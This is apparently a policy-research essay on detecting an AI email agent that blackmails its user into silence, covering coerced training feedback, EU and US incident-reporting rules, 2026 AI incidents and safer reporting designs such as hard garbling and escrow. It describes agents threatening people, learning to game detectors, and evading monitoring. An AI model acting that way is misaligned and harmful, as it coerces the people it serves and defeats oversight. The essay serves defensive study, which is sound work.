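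A coercer can demand a high score for its own misconduct, which breaks the paper's assumption. In the example, suppose the threat adds 10 only to the manager's score for threatening. If the agent threatens half the time and her fear lasts for only one step, that score averages 6, still below the 8 for asking. This agrees with the paper's suggestion that the method may still work if such actions are rare. But a threat to release her letters would frighten her for weeks. She would then score threatening at 11 every time, even at steps when the agent was behaving well, and the agent would learn to threaten.

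A simple choice between "approve" and "reject" is also a problem if the manager has to approve everything, because asking and threatening then get the same answer and the agent learns nothing from her.

Separate approval also requires more work from people, who have to judge actions that never happened and imagine their consequences. The company still needs someone to sign off on the action the agent takes, and that person is as exposed to threats as before.

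### Using judges the agent cannot reach

A developer could instead have outsiders rate copies of the exchanges. If the agent doesn't know who they are and can't write to them, it has no leverage over them. They can give the manager's exchange a low rating even though she approved it.

Using outsiders adds cost and delay. It also reduces the manager's privacy, because they may need to read the correspondence she wants to keep secret. They would recognise an open threat to send her letters to the board, but might miss a hint that only she understands, because they know less than she does about her work.

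An agent that trains on outsiders' ratings may also learn to produce such hints. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in one case an assistant whose booking tool had failed replaced one deception with another. It stopped claiming that it had booked a ticket and began talking users out of the trip. In the apple-collecting experiments, researchers penalised an agent whenever a detector flagged tampering. The detector had caught all the tampering by an earlier agent, but the new one learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84 percent of episodes. Developers should therefore withhold some outsiders' judgements from training and use them only to check the result.

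Rewarding good behaviour elsewhere is unlikely to make up for bad feedback. *It's Just a Small Weapon* trained models to answer harmful requests, and also tried rewarding them for following their constitution on some of the other prompts. This slowed the change, but after 120 steps the models still gave harmful answers to 65 percent of the disguised requests. The experiments did not involve threats, but they are a reason to remove coerced ratings from training rather than try to outweigh them.

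Sharma and colleagues propose that preference models account for the longer-term effects of an interaction on people. For coercion, when people are asked would matter as much as what they are asked. The manager might give an honest rating a month later if the agent had lost access to her mail by then, but not if it was still reading her answers.

The simplest precaution is to leave sign-offs out of training wherever the agent has leverage over the person signing. The developer gives up free data and some ability to tailor the agent to its users, but the model can no longer learn from a threat in one office to make threats in others. This doesn't make the manager any safer, because the agent still has her letters.

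## Checking incident reports and user complaints

The manager could still report the threat inside her company or complain to the agent's vendor. The EU, California and New York have also passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents to public authorities. The reporting deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so they don't help her while she is the only person who knows.

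### From the threat to the regulator

First, somebody must notice the threat. The manager notices it as soon as she reads the agent's message, but she is the only witness. If the agent had written to a shared team inbox, anyone on the team could have reported it.

The victim then has to tell someone, which a silencing threat forbids. If she confides in a colleague, he may stay quiet because she begs him to, or because the agent reads his mail too.

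Next, one of them has to file a report with the company's security team. The form will probably ask for evidence, and her evidence is a message that mentions her illness. The report may also pass through a mailbox or ticketing system that the agent can read. The agent could then threaten the security officer before he opens the case.

Executives and lawyers decide whether to report an incident to the developer or an authority. In a small company, one person may make this decision, and the agent could frighten them into recording the incident as a software fault. Even without a threat, the company may stay silent to avoid publicity.

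Finally, the developer usually has to send the official notice, and its staff can judge the incident only from their own records and what the manager's employer has told them.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of threatened people tell someone at work and that each of the three later steps succeeds half the time. Then only 2.5 percent of threats reach a regulator. Doubling the success rate of any one step would double that share, but if nobody tells anyone at work, no threats reach the regulator, however well the later steps work.

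The way an authority categorizes incidents can add another obstacle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries to examine how the United States might set up reporting for harms that AI systems cause. It leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise those systems, which is a reasonable limit for a study. But the manager can't tell whether the agent is acting alone or a hacker has hijacked it, so a form that made her choose would give her one more reason to abandon the report.

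### What the laws cover

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system puts it on the market and the deployer uses it. Here the deployer is the manager's employer. The table shows how four sets of rules apply to her case.

| Rules | Whose knowledge starts the clock | Does a threat to one manager count? | Can she report directly? | Whom the rules protect from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
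| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider or, where applicable, deployer | Possibly, if the system is high-risk | She can complain to an authority | People who report through their work, under a separate EU directive |
| EU code of practice | Developer, once it knows its model was involved | Possibly | Yes, if the developer or authority offers a channel | People who work for the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Almost certainly not | Only a "critical safety incident" | Mainly the developer's safety staff |
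| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Almost certainly not | Only a "critical safety incident" | Nobody specifically |

#### The EU

Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial copy of the law, includes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It covers events that directly or indirectly lead to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
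- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Coercion isn't on the list, so the manager's case would have to qualify through its effects. The threat might make her seriously ill. A lawyer could also argue that using her medical letters as leverage breaches data-protection law, which exists partly to protect a fundamental right. That argument would be harder if the agent had threatened to give her a bad reference.

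*Article 73*, in the European Commission's online edition as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must do so within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

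The article doesn't specify whether a company is "aware" of a threat that one employee has told nobody about. If the company counts as aware, the deadline could pass before anyone able to meet it has heard of the threat; otherwise, the countdown to the deadline may never start.

This duty does not apply yet. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An ordinary email assistant may well fall outside both groups. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on the duty, but the draft does not cover incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models.

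Developers of those models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how they can meet this duty. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, notes that signing the code is voluntary. A signatory has 15 days to report serious harm to mental or physical health or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

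The code expressly includes mental harm, which makes it easier to apply to coercion. But the reporting deadline starts to run only when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the manager's employer assumes that a human hacker wrote the message, it may never contact the developer.

Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users about any direct reporting channels. The searches should help them find harms that people mention outside the developer's own form. But a silenced victim is unlikely to have gone to the police or posted about the threat online.

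Signatories may not have to report defied threats either. If the manager refuses and the agent doesn't release the letters, there may be no serious harm, and the code would call the event a near miss. Signatories have to report patterns of near misses only where they can reasonably link them to a serious incident. Yet people who defy threats are the most likely to speak up, so their accounts are the easiest evidence for a developer to collect.

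A regulator can also receive fewer notices than there are victims, because a signatory may combine similar incidents in one report. That report must describe the victim or affected group, which might worry the manager. However, the code allows redactions where other EU law requires them.

Investigators can also lose evidence because of her silence. According to act legal, the Commission warns that signs of a coming incident are often scattered, lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the incident. Signatories must keep the information they gather about incidents for at least five years, but that can't restore messages deleted before anyone knew to investigate.

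#### California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), one source of "catastrophic risk" is a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be extortion if a human did it. But the risk must be that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage.

Blackmailing a manager into paying a supplier is far below that threshold, but blackmailing an engineer into switching off a safety system at a chemical plant might reach it if many people were hurt. The bill doesn't define a "single incident", so it is less clear how it would apply to an agent that threatened thousands of people separately.

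Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that hid its threats from the developer's logs might meet the first condition. An agent that only frightened a user into silence probably wouldn't, because it wouldn't have deceived the developer.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote New York's RAISE Act and uses the same threshold for extortion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

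The two states differ most in their deadlines. In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The shorter deadline makes little difference if a victim stays silent. Suppose the manager works in a plant where a coerced approval leads to a disaster, and she keeps the threat secret for a year. If the developer doesn't learn of its model's role until she speaks, the report would be due 368 days after the threat in New York and 380 days after it in California.

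California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Each state's responsible office must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public. Its annual summaries will cover only incidents it has reviewed, so a user's report could go unread and be left out of the summaries. The summaries are due starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

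According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, although legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with redactions. This secrecy may reassure a frightened person, but it also makes it harder for other victims to discover that they aren't alone.

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a developer's employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates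 to anyone who uses it.

Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. New York's bill has no section protecting staff, who would have to rely on other laws.

None of these provisions would help the manager much. The laws deal with retaliation by employers, and she works for a company that uses the agent, not for the agent's developer. A court can compensate someone for losing her job, but the board would still know what was in the manager's letters.

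### How incidents came to light in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show who tends to raise the alarm when an AI system does something it shouldn't. None is known to have involved a silencing threat.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a matplotlib maintainer's reputation | The agent, by publishing it, and then the maintainer | February |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face | Attack 11–13 July; disclosure 16 July |
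| Unauthorized actions during AISI's tests | AISI, which was running the agents | Events 25–28 July |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Evaluations from April; disclosure 30 July |
| Six cases of concerning behaviour by OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Disclosure 16 September |

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI might have found out without the disclosure. Hugging Face could announce a break-in without revealing anyone's private life, so its position was very different from the manager's.

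Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic breaches in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). They occurred during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so the earliest may have gone undisclosed for three months or more, even though Anthropic was running the evaluations itself.

With some problems, nobody outside the developer is able to complain. The Daily Beast's *AI Goes Rogue in Terrifying New Incident* describes one of OpenAI's six cases, in which an unreleased model edited 27 of its own notes and instructed itself to ignore its constraints. No customer was using the model, so OpenAI's staff and systems had to catch the behaviour.

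The target disclosed the incident in two of the table's five cases, and the organisation that ran or developed the models did in the other three. Five cases are too few to estimate what share of incidents depend on victims to report them, particularly since the table includes only incidents that somebody chose to disclose. But the cases show that affected people and organisations remain an important source of information even though developers can inspect their own agents, and an agent that could silence its targets would remove that source.

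### Where a user's complaint can stop

Unlike an incident report, a complaint to the vendor's support desk wouldn't require the manager to involve her employer, but she would still have to write it in enough detail for someone to act on. The vendor may then send a confirmation to the mailbox that the agent reads. If she becomes too frightened to answer further questions, a support worker may close the case, and the vendor may count it as resolved.

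Somebody also has to recognise the complaint as serious. A worker who handles hundreds of messages about misfiled email could label hers "unwanted message" and send it to the team that adjusts the agent's tone. If the vendor sorts complaints with the same model that runs the agent, the model could also fail to flag hers.

In the EU, she could go to an authority instead. *Article 85*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act to complain to the relevant national authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't require it to investigate each one.

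The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has its own reporting channels. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models, and a whistleblower tool. The manager's vendor might be able to use the channel for companies, but she would first have to tell the vendor about the threat.

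The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to give their identity and contact details. The whistleblower tool allows anonymous reports, but it is unclear whether she could use it, because she works for a deployer. The complaints page says the whistleblower tool is open to eligible people with a professional connection to AI "providers or deployers", while the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* mentions only people connected to providers. A frightened person in her position would have to work out whether she is eligible before she could safely ask for help.

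Neither route is designed for emergencies. In Anthropic's office simulation, one model gave the person it was coercing a seven-minute deadline. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that whistleblowers receive an acknowledgement within seven working days and learn within 14 whether the AI Office can handle the case. They should hear about any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

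The EU's general protection against retaliation has covered reports about AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. That may help someone who fears her employer more than she fears the agent. The manager fears both, because her employer doesn't know about her illness.

### Why complaint counts rank harms wrongly

Most people who have been wronged don't complain to an authority, even when nobody has threatened them. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys by the US Federal Trade Commission and found that 4.8 percent of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles disputes with businesses. At that rate, there are about 21 victims for every one who complains.

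These people had described the fraud to an interviewer, so most presumably knew something had gone wrong. Others may have complained to the seller or their bank, where a regulator wouldn't see the complaint. The figure concerns consumer fraud, not threats by an AI agent, but it shows how few complaints may reach an authority even when victims are free to speak.

A low complaint rate matters more because people complain about different harms at very different rates. A vendor therefore can't rely on complaint counts to decide which problem to fix first, as in this invented example.

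| Problem | Users affected | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misfiles email | 5,000 | 4% | 200 |
| Agent makes a wrong payment | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| Agent threatens the user | 100 | 2% | 2 |

A vendor that tackled the most common complaint first would start with the misfiled email. It could give more weight to serious problems, but a complaint about a threat would have to count 100 times as much as one about misfiled email for the two totals to match. Dividing each total by the share of victims who complain would correct the ranking, but only if the vendor knew that share for threats.

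Serious harms don't always produce fewer complaints, as the American figures on injured crime victims showed. Complaint counts are least reliable for harms that come with fear or shame, and a silencing threat can cause both.

Complaints can also fall while threats increase, if the threats become more convincing. A vendor that rewarded its product team for reducing complaints would then be rewarding it for a worsening problem.

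### Does a large number of users make a report likely?

Even if most victims keep quiet, a widely used agent might threaten so many people that somebody would speak. If each of *n* victims reports with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

This rises quickly with the number of victims.

| Chance that each victim reports | 10 victims | 100 victims | 1,000 victims |
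|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

This is a strong reply when threats are common and clumsy. An agent that threatened 1,000 people would be very unlikely to keep them all quiet if even one in 40 tended to report. But that is little comfort to the first ten victims, and the argument is weak against an agent that threatens only people it expects to give in, because such an agent would lower both the number of people threatened (*n*) and the chance that each one reports (*p*).

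The formula also assumes that victims decide independently whether to report. That may be wrong when copies of the same model write the threats. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the model has found a message that silences everyone, and a 10 percent chance that its message is weak and a quarter of victims report it. On average, 2.5 percent of victims report, as in the middle row of the table. But with 100 victims, the chance of at least one report is only about 10 percent, compared with 92 percent if they decided independently. Adding another 900 victims barely changes the 10 percent figure, because a message that silences everyone would silence them too.

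A vendor can create the same problem without the agent's help. If each of 100 victims has a 5 percent chance of complaining to the vendor, the vendor is almost certain to receive at least one complaint. But if there is a 50 percent chance that the vendor has a policy of passing such complaints to a regulator, and otherwise it passes on none, the regulator has only about a 50 percent chance of hearing of any. If the vendor instead decided separately whether to pass on each complaint, with the same 50 percent chance, the regulator's chance would be 92 percent.

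The agent could also threaten a whole group at once, for example by telling everyone in an office that it will release all their secrets if any one of them talks. It then doesn't need to know who complained, so being one of many possible reporters no longer protects anyone. Someone willing to risk her own secrets may not be willing to risk her colleagues', and they may press her to keep quiet.

If the members of a group know that they have all received the same threat, however, they can discuss it, and they don't face the isolation that helps keep the manager silent. Whether they then report it may depend on whether they can talk somewhere the agent can't listen. One public complaint could also encourage others, in which case victims' decisions would again be linked, but this time the link would lead to more reports.

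## Setting up reports that threatened people can make

A company can't stop every threat, but it can limit what a coercer learns when somebody answers a question truthfully. The best field test of this idea took place at a garment maker in Bangladesh, where supervisors were making the threats.

### Hard garbling in two factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers at two plants by telephone for *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*. They asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened her or harassed her physically or sexually in the past year. One of their examples of a threat was a supervisor saying he would harm the worker unless she met his demands. The email agent makes the same kind of threat to the manager.

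The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling. In the garbled version, the software marked two of every ten records in advance and stored them as "yes" whatever the worker said. Interviewers explained that the system would always record a "yes" as "yes" and would sometimes record a "no" as "yes".

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
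|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

Garbling added between four and five reports per hundred workers for each type, so the relative increases differ mainly because the starting rates differ.

Two other measures did much less. Some interviewers first chatted with the worker about family and hobbies, which had no clear effect overall. It may have helped women and put men off, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor had at most a weak effect, and only on reports of physical harassment. It also made it impossible to tell which teams had a problem. Some evidence suggests that both measures helped more when the researchers combined them with garbling.

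Confusion doesn't seem to explain the increases under garbling, even though workers had under seven years of schooling on average. The researchers tested workers' understanding with two true-or-false questions about the system, and 8.8 percent got at least one wrong. Counting all of those workers' answers as "no" still left increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points. The interviewers also asked everybody a direct, sensitive question about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers who had just answered garbled questions were no more likely to say "yes", so the garbling script doesn't seem to have made them more trusting in general.

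But that script also told workers it was safe to report, and Boudreau and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effects of the reassurance and the protection. A test in which the software changed only one answer in 100 would help, because workers would get the same reassurance but much weaker protection. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) registers a follow-up trial that compares higher and lower garbling rates, with a target of 5,377 workers.

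The first trial also gives a rough reporting rate for a workplace, which is closer to the manager's situation than Mexican telephone extortion. Among workers who told the interviewer directly about threats, 43 percent had also used one of the factory's internal channels, which implies that the company would have known about threats against 3.7 percent of workers. The garbled answers put the share of workers threatened at 13.5 percent, so the internal channels were picking up roughly a quarter of the cases that workers would disclose in a safer survey. Some victims probably stayed silent even in that survey.

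### Recovering the reporting rate

Garbling makes each record unreliable, but the company can still estimate how many people said "yes". Let *r* be the share who did, *g* the share of "no" answers that the software records as "yes", and *y* the share of all records that say "yes". The records contain every real "yes" plus a share *g* of the rest:

*y* = *r* + *g*(1 − *r*).

Solving for *r* gives

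*r* = (*y* − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

If *g* is 20 percent and *y* is 24.6 percent, *r* is 4.6/0.8, or about 5.8 percent. In a survey of 1,000 people, about 58 said "yes" and the software recorded about 188 of the other 942 as "yes" too, for a total of 246.

Chance can easily distort such a small difference. If the software randomises each of the 1,000 answers separately, the garbling alone adds a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Fixing the number of forced answers in advance, as the researchers did, reduces this to about 0.4 points. But it also weakens the protection. If a supervisor knows that the software forced two "yes" answers in a team of ten and he sees three, he knows that somebody complained.

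The company also can no longer act firmly on a single record, because only 58 of the 246 recorded "yes" answers, or 23 percent, are real. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), the researchers' summary, suggests measures like training or a more thorough yearly review for the supervisor, and says that firing him would require further investigation.

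A company can investigate an AI agent much more easily, because it can read the agent's messages. Suppose it garbles 20 percent of "no" answers by recording them as "yes", and inspects the agent behind every recorded "yes". A complaint is then five times as likely as a "no" to lead to an inspection. This ratio is below the limit of 9.7 in the earlier model of retaliation, so the agent in that example would gain nothing by silencing its user. If the agent lost only a tenth as much by retaliating, the company would have to garble about 44 percent of "no" answers.

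### Why the software has to do the randomising

In randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, the respondent rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. She might say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and answer truthfully otherwise. An outsider then can't tell whether her "yes" came from the die.

This protection fails if frightened people ignore the die and say "no". Suppose 6 percent of workers are victims and willing to say so. If everybody else obeys the die, about 37 percent of all answers are "yes", and only 16 percent of those come from victims. If just one in ten of the others obeys, that share rises to 66 percent. Saying "yes" is then dangerous, so fewer people will do it, which increases the danger for those who still do. Software that changes the answers prevents this, because it turns a fifth of "no" answers into "yes" even if every worker says "no".

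In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2019), Chassang and Zehnder found in laboratory experiments that people behaved more as theory predicts once they could learn from others' experience. They concluded that organisations can't rely on randomised response for regular use. The published version (2024) confirms that hard garbling did better than direct questions, but also says that randomised response worked better than expected. Randomised response may still suit a one-off survey run by strangers, because respondents don't have to trust anyone else to add the noise.

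Hard garbling does require that trust. In the factory survey, the interviewer heard the worker's real answer, a fact disclosed in the script. One interviewer didn't follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers had to discard her interviews. Over time, supervisors could also respond with harsher threats, and workers could learn to make false accusations under the same protection.

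### Asking witnesses

Witnesses may be more willing to talk than victims. In a 2017 survey, interviewers recruited 1,500 Bangladeshi garment workers outside their factories. About 20 percent said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1 percent said they had suffered it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11 percent and 0.1 percent. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) included these results in slides on the same research.

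Twenty people on a factory floor can see one supervisor hit one worker, so one victim in every hundred workers could account for both figures, and the gap doesn't mean that 19 of every 20 victims lied. But if workers had been asked only about their own experience, physical harassment would have looked rare in workplaces where a fifth of them had seen it. The later garbled survey found a rate of 5.7 percent, which suggests that some victims were also hiding it, though that survey covered different factories.

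Witnesses may also stay silent because, as Boudreau and colleagues point out, they run the same risk of retaliation as victims and may gain less from speaking. Only the manager saw the agent's message, but a colleague might have noticed that she had begun approving requests she used to reject. A company should therefore ask witnesses about changes like this as well as about open threats. Witness questions will work best where several people share an inbox or a chat with the agent.

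### Other ways to hide a report

Several other designs limit what a coercer can find out. The table applies each to an agent that reads its user's mail.

| Design | What the agent can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard garbling | Perhaps the recorded answer, and whether an inspection follows | A single "yes" proves little |
| Real and fake passwords | That she logged in, and an answer that may not count | She may mix them up, or the agent may see both |
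| Escrow | Nothing until a second complaint matches | Most complaints may never match |
| Duress code | What looks like an ordinary approval | The approval has to seem to work |
| A channel outside the agent's reach | Nothing, if no trace of the contact reaches it | Someone has to set it up before the threat |

#### Ballots and fake passwords

A secret ballot protects voters because a voter can't prove how she voted, even if she wants to. If she could, someone threatening her would demand the proof. She loses this protection when she votes from home, since the coercer can stand behind her and watch the screen.

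*TRIP* (2022), a paper on online voting, describes a remedy in which each voter has a real credential and can also have fake ones. A vote cast with either looks the same, and the count later removes the fake votes without revealing which they were. A company could similarly give each employee a real password and a fake one for its reporting system. If the agent told the manager to log in and answer "no" while it watched, she would use the fake password, then answer truthfully later with the real one.

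*E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) tested fake credentials with 150 people, a quarter of whom had faced coercion or knew someone who had. Of the 150, 96 percent understood the idea and 90 percent managed to vote with their real credential. That is encouraging for a new system, but a victim among the other 10 percent might believe she had reported a threat when she hadn't, and real fear would probably cause more mistakes.

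A coercer can also forbid a person to vote, an attack that *TRIP* calls forced abstention. Similarly, the agent could tell the manager never to open the reporting system. If the company asks everyone to log in once a month, it can notice her absence, but it must then follow up every absence in some other way. Neither password helps if the agent can see everything she types.

#### Escrow

An escrow holds a complaint in confidence until someone else names the same party. It is meant for people who would speak if they weren't the only one. The best-known example is Callisto, an American nonprofit for survivors of sexual assault at universities. As Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) describe it, a survivor submits encrypted information that identifies the assailant, such as a social media account. If another survivor enters the same account, a counsellor contacts each of them separately, and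 neither learns who the other is without consent.

According to WCBE (2017), 30 percent of those who logged in chose the matching option, compared with 20 percent who made a formal report. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger repeat Callisto's finding that its users were six times more likely to report an assault, but people who already wanted to report may have been more likely to visit the site.

Matches are uncommon, however, and a complaint without a match stays in escrow. Callisto reported matches for 10 percent of escrowed records since 2015, and for 15 percent in its third year. D Law Group's *Callisto*, a law firm's blog post, gives a rate of about one in 40 survivors who opted in, but it is a weak source and counts people rather than records.

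The Bangladeshi survey suggests that workplace escrows could have the same problem. Of the teams where at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, only 8 percent had a second who did. For threats, the figure was 17 percent. Boudreau and colleagues take this as a reason not to require several accusers. But the survey covered a median of seven workers per team, and teams averaged 53. If 7.7 percent of workers were willing to report sexual harassment, a team of 53 would have about four of them, so an escrow that everybody used could find matches far more often.

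Whether complaints about AI agents match depends on what the users enter. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes an escrow that matches two complaints only if their identifying details are the same. The manager is her agent's only user, so a complaint that identified that one agent would never match another. If she instead chose the product from a list, her complaint could match one from another company. That match would be informative because both agents run on the same model.

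The 2018 design also lets each person decide how many matching complaints must be released with hers. Suppose one person needs no others, a second needs one and a third needs two. The first complaint is released at once and triggers the release of the second, and those two trigger the release of the third, so one person willing to complain alone can lead to the release of complaints from several who are not.

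An escrow that waits for a match has to attract more complaints to make up for the ones that never find a match. If an agent threatens ten people and each has a 2.5 percent chance of complaining openly, the chance of at least one complaint is 22 percent. With an escrow that needs two complaints, each person's chance of filing would have to rise to 10 percent for the chance of a match to reach 26 percent.

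Coercers can also use an escrow to look for complaints about themselves. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own accounts, so Callisto's counsellors first have to check that each report is genuine. An AI agent could file a false complaint against its own product from its user's mailbox and wait to see whether anyone got in touch. Callisto requires a university email address, but if a company similarly required a work address, its confirmations would go to the mailbox the agent was using.

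Finally, an escrow may shut down, so anyone who sets one up should decide beforehand what will then happen to the stored complaints. Callisto (2024) announced in September 2024 that it would probably have to close for lack of money, though it recovered, according to its *From Darkness to Light* (2024).

#### Duress codes

Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch the alarm off but silently calls for help. The manager could similarly have two approval codes. Both would look like consent to the agent, but one would alert a person outside the office.

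If the company blocks the payment, the agent will notice, and if the payment goes through, the company loses the money. Delaying all large payments by, say, one day would give someone time to step in before the two codes had visibly different results. Requests for wider access are harder to handle because the agent can try the new access immediately, but the company could delay those too.

No published study seems to have tested duress codes against an AI agent. The nearest evidence is the voting study, in which one person in ten failed to use the right credential even though they were under no threat. People may also enter the duress code by accident, so the first response to an alert should be discreet and easy to reverse.

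#### A channel the agent can't read

All of these designs fail if the agent can watch the whole exchange. The simplest protection is to contact people through a channel it can't access, such as a private telephone or a meeting in person. The Bangladeshi interviewers phoned workers outside working hours, when the workers could find a private place to talk.

The main difficulty was reaching the workers. Of those the interviewers tried to recruit, 63 percent completed the survey. Most of the rest never came to the phone, probably often because the company's list of numbers was out of date. Of the workers the interviewers reached, 96 percent agreed to take part. A company should therefore collect workers' private numbers before it installs an agent and keep them up to date. It should also keep the calls out of any calendar or contact list that the agent can open, and make sure that the agent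 can't listen through the user's phone or laptop.

### A procedure for the manager's company

The manager's company could combine the most useful of these measures. Nobody has tested the combination on AI agents, so the company should try it on a small scale first.

1. Before the agent starts work, the company gives each user a telephone number for a named person who can cut off the agent's access at any hour. It explains the steps below to everyone in person.
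2. Every three months, an outside interviewer calls each user on a private phone. The interviewer asks whether the agent has threatened her, and whether she has seen it put pressure on anyone else.
3. Software records 20 percent of "no" answers as "yes". The interviewer keeps no notes of the real answers.
4. The company inspects the agent behind every recorded "yes", starting with a copy of the messages it has sent and opening other mail only if necessary.
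5. If the inspector finds a threat, the company cuts off the agent's access to mail before it speaks to anybody in the office. It pauses the same agent in all other offices at the same time, so that the pause doesn't point to one user.

With 500 users, five of whom report a threat, the company would inspect 104 agents, including 99 whose users had said "no". That is a lot of work for five cases, although much of it is reading messages the company already has. The company must also make clear that a recorded "yes" isn't an accusation, or the 99 users will have to explain complaints they never made.

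The manager can answer "yes" on the phone, and if the agent notices the inspection, it can't be sure she caused it. If the agent gives her only minutes to comply, a quarterly survey won't help, and she would have to call the emergency number.

### A victim who fears any investigation

This procedure still fails a manager who believes that the agent will release her letters if anyone investigates. With 20 percent garbling, a "no" gives her a one in five chance of an inspection, and a "yes" makes one certain. Being able to deny that she complained does not protect her, because the agent will retaliate whether or not she did. At these rates, any threatened harm above 4.75 in the units of the earlier model would silence her, and she may consider losing her privacy far worse than that. She may even resent the survey for putting her at risk after she has done everything the agent asked.

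If her belief is wrong, the company could help by showing all its users, before any threat, that inspectors work from copies the agent can't see and that the company holds the agent's messages to new recipients for review. A manager who trusts these safeguards has much less to fear from an inspection.

But she may be right. The agent could have copied the letters to an outside service that will publish them if the agent stops sending a signal. In that case, cutting off the agent's access would cause the harm she fears. A safer way to report doesn't solve this, because her danger comes from what the company does after it learns of the threat. The company would have to discover the threat without her and find the copies before it acted against the agent.

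## Choosing and testing signals that do not need the victim

A manager who believes that any investigation will release her letters has reason to answer "no", however safely the company asks. But the agent has to open the letters and write to her to make the threat, and both actions leave traces. The company can find the threat by examining the agent's conduct, even if she never mentions it.

### Recorded jail calls

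Some prosecutors use this approach when domestic-violence victims withdraw their accusations. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Prosecuting Witness Tampering, Bail Jumping, and Battering From Behind Bars* describes how it began in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin. In 2001 a woman told the district attorney's office that friends of her jailed abuser were following her. Prosecutors asked the jail who had visited him and learned that it also recorded his phone calls. In the recordings, the abuser asked three friends to find and kill her before she could testify. He received a sentence of more than 20 years.

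The office then began checking calls in other cases. In one, a woman who had been cooperating suddenly said that taking part was against her religion. The case involved more than 400 calls, and in some her husband told her he had every right to beat her and that she shouldn't have told the police. Prosecutors convicted him without her testimony. Defendants normally have a right to confront the witnesses against them, but prosecutors can use recordings like these to show that a defendant gave up that right by keeping the witness away.

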